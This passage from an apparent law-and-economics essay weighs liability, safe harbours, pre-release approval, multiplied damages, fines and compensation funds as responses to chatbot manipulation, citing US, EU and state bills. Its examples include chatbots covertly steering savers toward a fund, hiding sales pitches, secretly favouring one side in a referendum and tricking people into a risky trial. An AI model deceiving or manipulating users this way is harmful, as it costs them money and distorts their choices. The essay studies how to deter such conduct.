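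Specific causation is harder to prove. In the trial, people who talked to the chatbot were 2.5 times as likely to choose the fund, which implies a 60% chance that the chatbot caused a given purchase, just enough for the customer to win. But with 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.9 to 3.2, and the customer loses if the ratio is below 2, because the chance is then below 50%. The company can also argue that the participants weren't investing their own savings, and that the restored instruction may have differed from the tested one.

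Most chatbots will have smaller effects. In those cases, the trial's results help the company, because the evidence that proves general causation also shows that any one buyer would probably have bought without the chatbot.

### The incentive not to test

A cautious company lawyer might conclude that the company shouldn't have run the trial. US evidence rules generally stop claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove fault, but they don't give the same protection to a worrying test result from before the injury.

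Some invented figures show how strong the incentive can be. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that its chatbot is dangerous. A dangerous chatbot will cost customers $10 million unless the company spends $3 million fixing it. A test costs $200,000 and is always accurate. Customers can expect to recover 10% of their losses if the company never tested, but 60% if they can show that the company knew of the danger and released the chatbot anyway.

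If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. If it tests and gets a bad result, it will fix the chatbot for $3 million rather than pay $6 million in damages. Its expected cost with testing is therefore $200,000 for the test plus 30% of $3 million, or $1.1 million. The company expects to save $800,000 by not testing, even though testing would be much better for society, because an untested chatbot causes expected losses of $3 million.

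| Rule | Company's expected cost without a test | With a test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use the result in court | $300,000 | $1.1 million | Doesn't test |
| Customers can't use the result | $300,000 | $500,000 | Doesn't test |
| Court assumes the worst if there was no test | $1.8 million | $1.1 million | Tests and fixes the chatbot |
| The same, but only one victim in ten sues | At most $300,000 | At most $500,000 | Doesn't test |

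If test results are kept out of court, companies aren't penalized for testing, but they also lose the reason to act on what they find. In the second row, a company with a bad result would rather pay $1 million in damages than $3 million for the fix. Keeping results out of court therefore makes sense only if they go to a regulator who can order the fix. In a limited version of this from aviation, US pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA database can usually avoid a penalty, though the report doesn't protect them from lawsuits. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a similar proposal to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents.

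An adverse inference, under which the court assumes that a missing test would have gone badly, works well in the third row. US courts already let juries draw such inferences about evidence that a party deliberately destroyed, but extending this to tests that nobody ran would be new. EU product liability law partly achieves the same result in a different way. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence depends on the knowledge that existed, regardless of what the manufacturer chose to find out.

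The last row matters most for hidden manipulation. If few victims sue, the threat of consequences in court has little force, so the law has to require the test and say what the company must do if the result is bad.

### What compliance should be worth

A company that has passed the required test will want that to count in its favor if it is sued. The law could give the company full immunity from damages, treat the pass as evidence of due care, or ignore the pass. US law already takes more than one of these approaches. As Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out, the Supreme Court has held that federal approval can block damages claims over medical devices, but not over drugs.

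Granting immunity to parties that meet a safety standard is dangerous mainly because standards are usually minimums. In the version of Shavell's example where liability works best, the ideal standard alongside liability is $70 of care, because most parties will spend more than that to avoid being sued. If meeting the standard made them immune, they would all stop at $70. The average cost of care and accidents would rise from $94.73 to about $120, well above the $96.12 under a stricter standard without liability. Lawmakers would therefore have to raise the standard before granting immunity.

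Schwartzstein and Shleifer make the best case for immunity, based on their worry that mistaken verdicts drive out safe and useful firms. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one, the firms it judges safe should be immune. If it sometimes does, immunity is still best as long as even an unsafe firm that skips its precautions does more good than harm. Otherwise, the law should reduce damages instead of granting immunity, and set them at the highest level that drives no safe firm out.

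That award can still be large. Suppose every safe chatbot earns its company at least $100,000 and has a 5% chance of an accident, and courts wrongly blame the company for one in five of these accidents. The company then has a 1% chance of paying, so it will stay in business with awards of up to $10 million.

By this reasoning, immunity might suit a chatbot that helps people quit smoking, because even a badly designed one might upset some users and still do a lot of good. It wouldn't suit the savings app in the earlier illustration, which cost customers an average of $638 each, probably more than its advice was worth.

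Treating a passed pre-release test as evidence of due care seems the best general rule for manipulation. It gives some protection to a company whose AI gave frank advice to someone who was then unlucky. That company may need the protection more than a manipulator does, since its customers know whose advice they followed. But the evidence should count only for the version and the kind of harm that the company tested, and only if the company disclosed all its results. Ignoring compliance altogether would give companies less reason to cooperate with testers.

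### Safe harbours in current law and bills

California has considered both immunity and the weaker forms of credit in a single bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version would have given developers a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if a private body had certified their AI system. Certifiers had to address several risks, including "malign persuasion". In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes the reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, and that certifiers would audit their own independence.

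Legislators then weakened the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. The version that became law in September 2026 weakened the defence further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a damages claim. Audits are voluntary, and the law omits the earlier list of risks, which included malign persuasion. Auditors may take payment from the company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. This rule is weaker than the random assignment that worked in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

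Maryland's House Bill 712 would presume a product wasn't defective if its developer had tested it to industry standards, reduced and disclosed foreseeable risks, and considered children. The bill comes unusually close to covering manipulation because its definition of harm includes financial injury and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior".

Illinois considered a broader shield in SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A developer could meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's, according to BillTrack50. The state instead enacted SB 315, which requires leading developers to submit their safety frameworks to yearly outside audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright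 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They will do little about manipulation because the law is about mass casualties and property damage, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

Other proposals would give developers no credit for compliance. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had followed industry practice. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be a tort or crime if a person did it. This avoids asking whether a chatbot can have intentions. But the bill exempts developers if a user, or an intermediary that modified the system, intended the conduct. So it wouldn't help the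 pensioner, because the fraudster meant to deceive her, and it might not help the savings customer.

Congress hasn't settled the matter. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One Senate bill would greatly help the savings customer by making developers liable for financial harm and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Deployers who contributed to the harm would share liability, and courts wouldn't enforce contract terms that waive customers' rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would instead give developers immunity if they publish a model card and design specifications. PYMNTS reports that it covers only the use of AI by licensed professionals, so a chatbot that deals directly with savers wouldn't qualify.

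The EU gives companies very little immunity from damages. Under its new product liability rules, meeting a safety requirement doesn't excuse a defect unless the requirement itself caused it. If a product breaks a relevant requirement, the court presumes it was defective. The AI Act protects companies from fines when they test products in official "sandboxes" under a regulator's supervision and follow the agreed plan in good faith, but they must still compensate anyone they hurt.

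### Relying mainly on liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main means of governing AI. Developers impose risks on other people, and making them pay for the harm corrects this directly. Like Shavell, Weil favours liability partly because companies know their own risks better than regulators do. Weil adds that rules can require only known precautions, whereas strict liability gives companies a reason to invent better ones.

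Weil's most original proposal deals with harms too large for anyone to pay for. In one example, an AI system tricks people into joining a risky drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim should receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk while the company still exists and courts still function.

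Weil would also make developers carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk couldn't deploy the model. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation before harm occurs.

The proposal is strong when a harm is visible but the company couldn't pay for the worst case. It is much weaker when victims don't know that anyone harmed them. Participants in the drug trial find out they were harmed because they fall ill. But if only five of the 100 sued and each won the same $20 million, the company would pay $100 million for a $2 billion risk, and it would pay nothing if nobody sued.

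Weil argues that a tax works better than lawsuits for climate change because the harm is so diffuse, but expects AI harms to be more concentrated and traceable. That may be right for cyber attacks, but manipulation that costs millions of people a few dollars each looks more like climate change. Weil also argues that juries are better placed to judge risk than regulators because they have seen how the system failed. But hidden manipulation can go on for years without an obvious failure for a jury to examine.

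Requiring insurance would help compensate victims, but it may not prevent the harm. If the savings start-up had to carry a $20 million policy, about 1,500 customers could recover their full losses instead of about 150. But premiums reflect only the claims that victims bring, so if q is low, the company would still have little reason to change the chatbot.

Liability might also lead AI developers to eliminate the small accidents that are evidence of a risk without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this possibility in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes setting punitive damages largely by how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. Similarly, a company sued over false deadlines might start steering customers by leaving out facts instead. Courts would then have to punish the steering itself, which requires sales data that individual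 customers lack.

Weil doesn't claim that liability can do everything, and says that it can't handle political disinformation or election interference.

### Approval before release

The opposite approach is to keep a chatbot off the market until a regulator approves it. The best argument for this comes from medicine. A patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible, so lawsuits and word of mouth are poor ways to find out which drugs work. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show that a drug is effective before selling it. Someone who buys a fund after talking to a chatbot likewise can't tell whether the chatbot influenced the decision. Controlled trials can measure the effects of both drugs and chatbots.

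Approval also makes the company produce the evidence, which it can do far more cheaply than its customers can. Approval doesn't depend on q or on the company's assets, but it does depend on the regulator.

But a drug stays the same after approval, whereas the savings company can change its chatbot's behaviour in a minute. Approval also delays every product, including harmless ones, and on the earlier figures, delay was justified only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous. For political speech, approval also risks giving officials a veto.

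Licensing the company may be better than licensing the chatbot. US investment advisers must register with the SEC or a state and put their clients' interests first. A regulator can bar a dishonest adviser without approving each conversation. Regulators could treat companies that use chatbots to give financial advice or therapy the same way, using random checks instead of approving every version.

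Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. Because it addresses catastrophic risk, it might remove state protections against manipulation without replacing them. The new Congress may choose differently, since Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

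### Multiplied damages, fines and funds

Multiplying damages by 1/q would, in theory, make up for the victims who never sue. US courts have occasionally reasoned this way. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a motel knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs, and a jury awarded two guests $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the award, partly because the motel would otherwise profit from the times it wasn't caught. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. So a legislature would probably have to put the multiplier in a statute.

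It would then have to choose a number. If it thinks q is 0.05, it will multiply damages by 20. The table shows what a company with ample assets would expect to pay if that guess is wrong.

| True q | Correct multiplier | Expected payment with a multiplier of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 40% of the harm |
| 0.03 | 33 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 200% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 400% |

A company can lower its q, and so move up the table, by hiding its manipulation. In the earlier illustration, q was about 0.03 when the chatbot hid its sales pitch, and here that company would pay only 60% of the harm it causes. A company that openly nags its customers might have a q of 0.2 and pay four times the harm it causes.

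For a company with few assets, the multiplier hardly matters. Suppose the savings start-up has $2 million and 10,000 customers, 480 of whom lose $13,300 each because of the chatbot. The total harm is about $6.4 million. With damages of $266,000 per successful claim, the start-up can pay only seven people in full. In every row of the table, it would pay out its whole $2 million, or about 31% of the harm.

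Public fines avoid some of this guesswork, because a regulator knows how often it inspects. If it audits one savings app in four, chosen at random, and an audit reliably finds the manipulation, the fine should be four times the harm. A company with $2 million can then pay the full fine for harm of up to $500,000, compared with $100,000 under a multiplier of 20. The regulator can estimate the harm from sales data without identifying victims.

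A compensation fund can pay victims without a lawsuit. The US vaccine injury programme, financed by a small tax on each dose, presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear soon enough after the injection. A similar fund could use the company's account records to pay all 548 buyers in the savings illustration about 9% of their losses. The buyers would not have to notice anything wrong or hire a lawyer.

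A fund that charged every company the same amount wouldn't deter manipulation. The charge could instead depend on trial results, so that a company whose chatbot caused 48 extra sales per 1,000 customers would pay eight times as much as one whose chatbot caused six. This would resemble the tax that Weil thinks suits diffuse harms. It would also tax honest persuasion, so lawmakers should limit it to sales in which the chatbot's operator has a conflict of interest.

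### Which mix suits which case

The right combination depends on where a lawsuit would fail.

| Case | Does the victim notice? | Can the victim prove causation? | Can the defendant pay? | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster using a general chatbot | Usually | Usually, against the fraudster | Rarely, if anyone finds the fraudster | Safeguards at the developer |
| Companion chatbot and dependent teenager | The family may, often too late | Sometimes, from the logs | Not always | Liability with compulsory insurance |
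| Biased financial advice | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on the company | Disclosure, random audits and fines |
| Mass political persuasion | Hardly ever | No | Beside the point | Disclosure and outside audits |

In fraud cases, the developer is the only party within legal reach that can prevent much of the harm. Before release, testers can check how readily a model helps with scams. Monitoring can then catch accounts that send the same plea to hundreds of pensioners. Liability is useful against developers that skip these steps. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Victims also need money sooner than a lawsuit can provide. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason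 to stop suspicious transfers, whichever chatbot wrote the message.

Regulation should rely most on liability in the teenager's case. Researchers can't ethically reproduce months of dependence in an experiment, so some dangers will be discovered only in the logs of a real tragedy. Testers can then replay those conversations with each new model. Immunity for certified products would do the most damage here, because this is where the threat of a lawsuit is most credible. Illinois's SB 3261, which Anthropic supports, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). Insurance would protect families against another company like Character.AI. But a teenager who only loses sleep and friends is unlikely to sue, so companies should also have to test how their chatbots respond when a young user tries to leave.

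The savings customer needs regulation more than a better right to sue. If the company has to disclose its instructions and keep its logs, a regulator can find the steering, fine the company and order refunds from account records. Private lawsuits are still worth allowing, especially group claims over a written instruction, because they give customers some recourse if the regulator is slow.

Damages have almost no role in regulating political persuasion, and requiring a licence to persuade would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one side in a referendum should face a penalty for the secrecy. Since nobody can assign a distorted vote a value in money, the penalty would have to be based on something measurable, such as the company's revenue or the number of conversations in which the chatbot followed the instruction.
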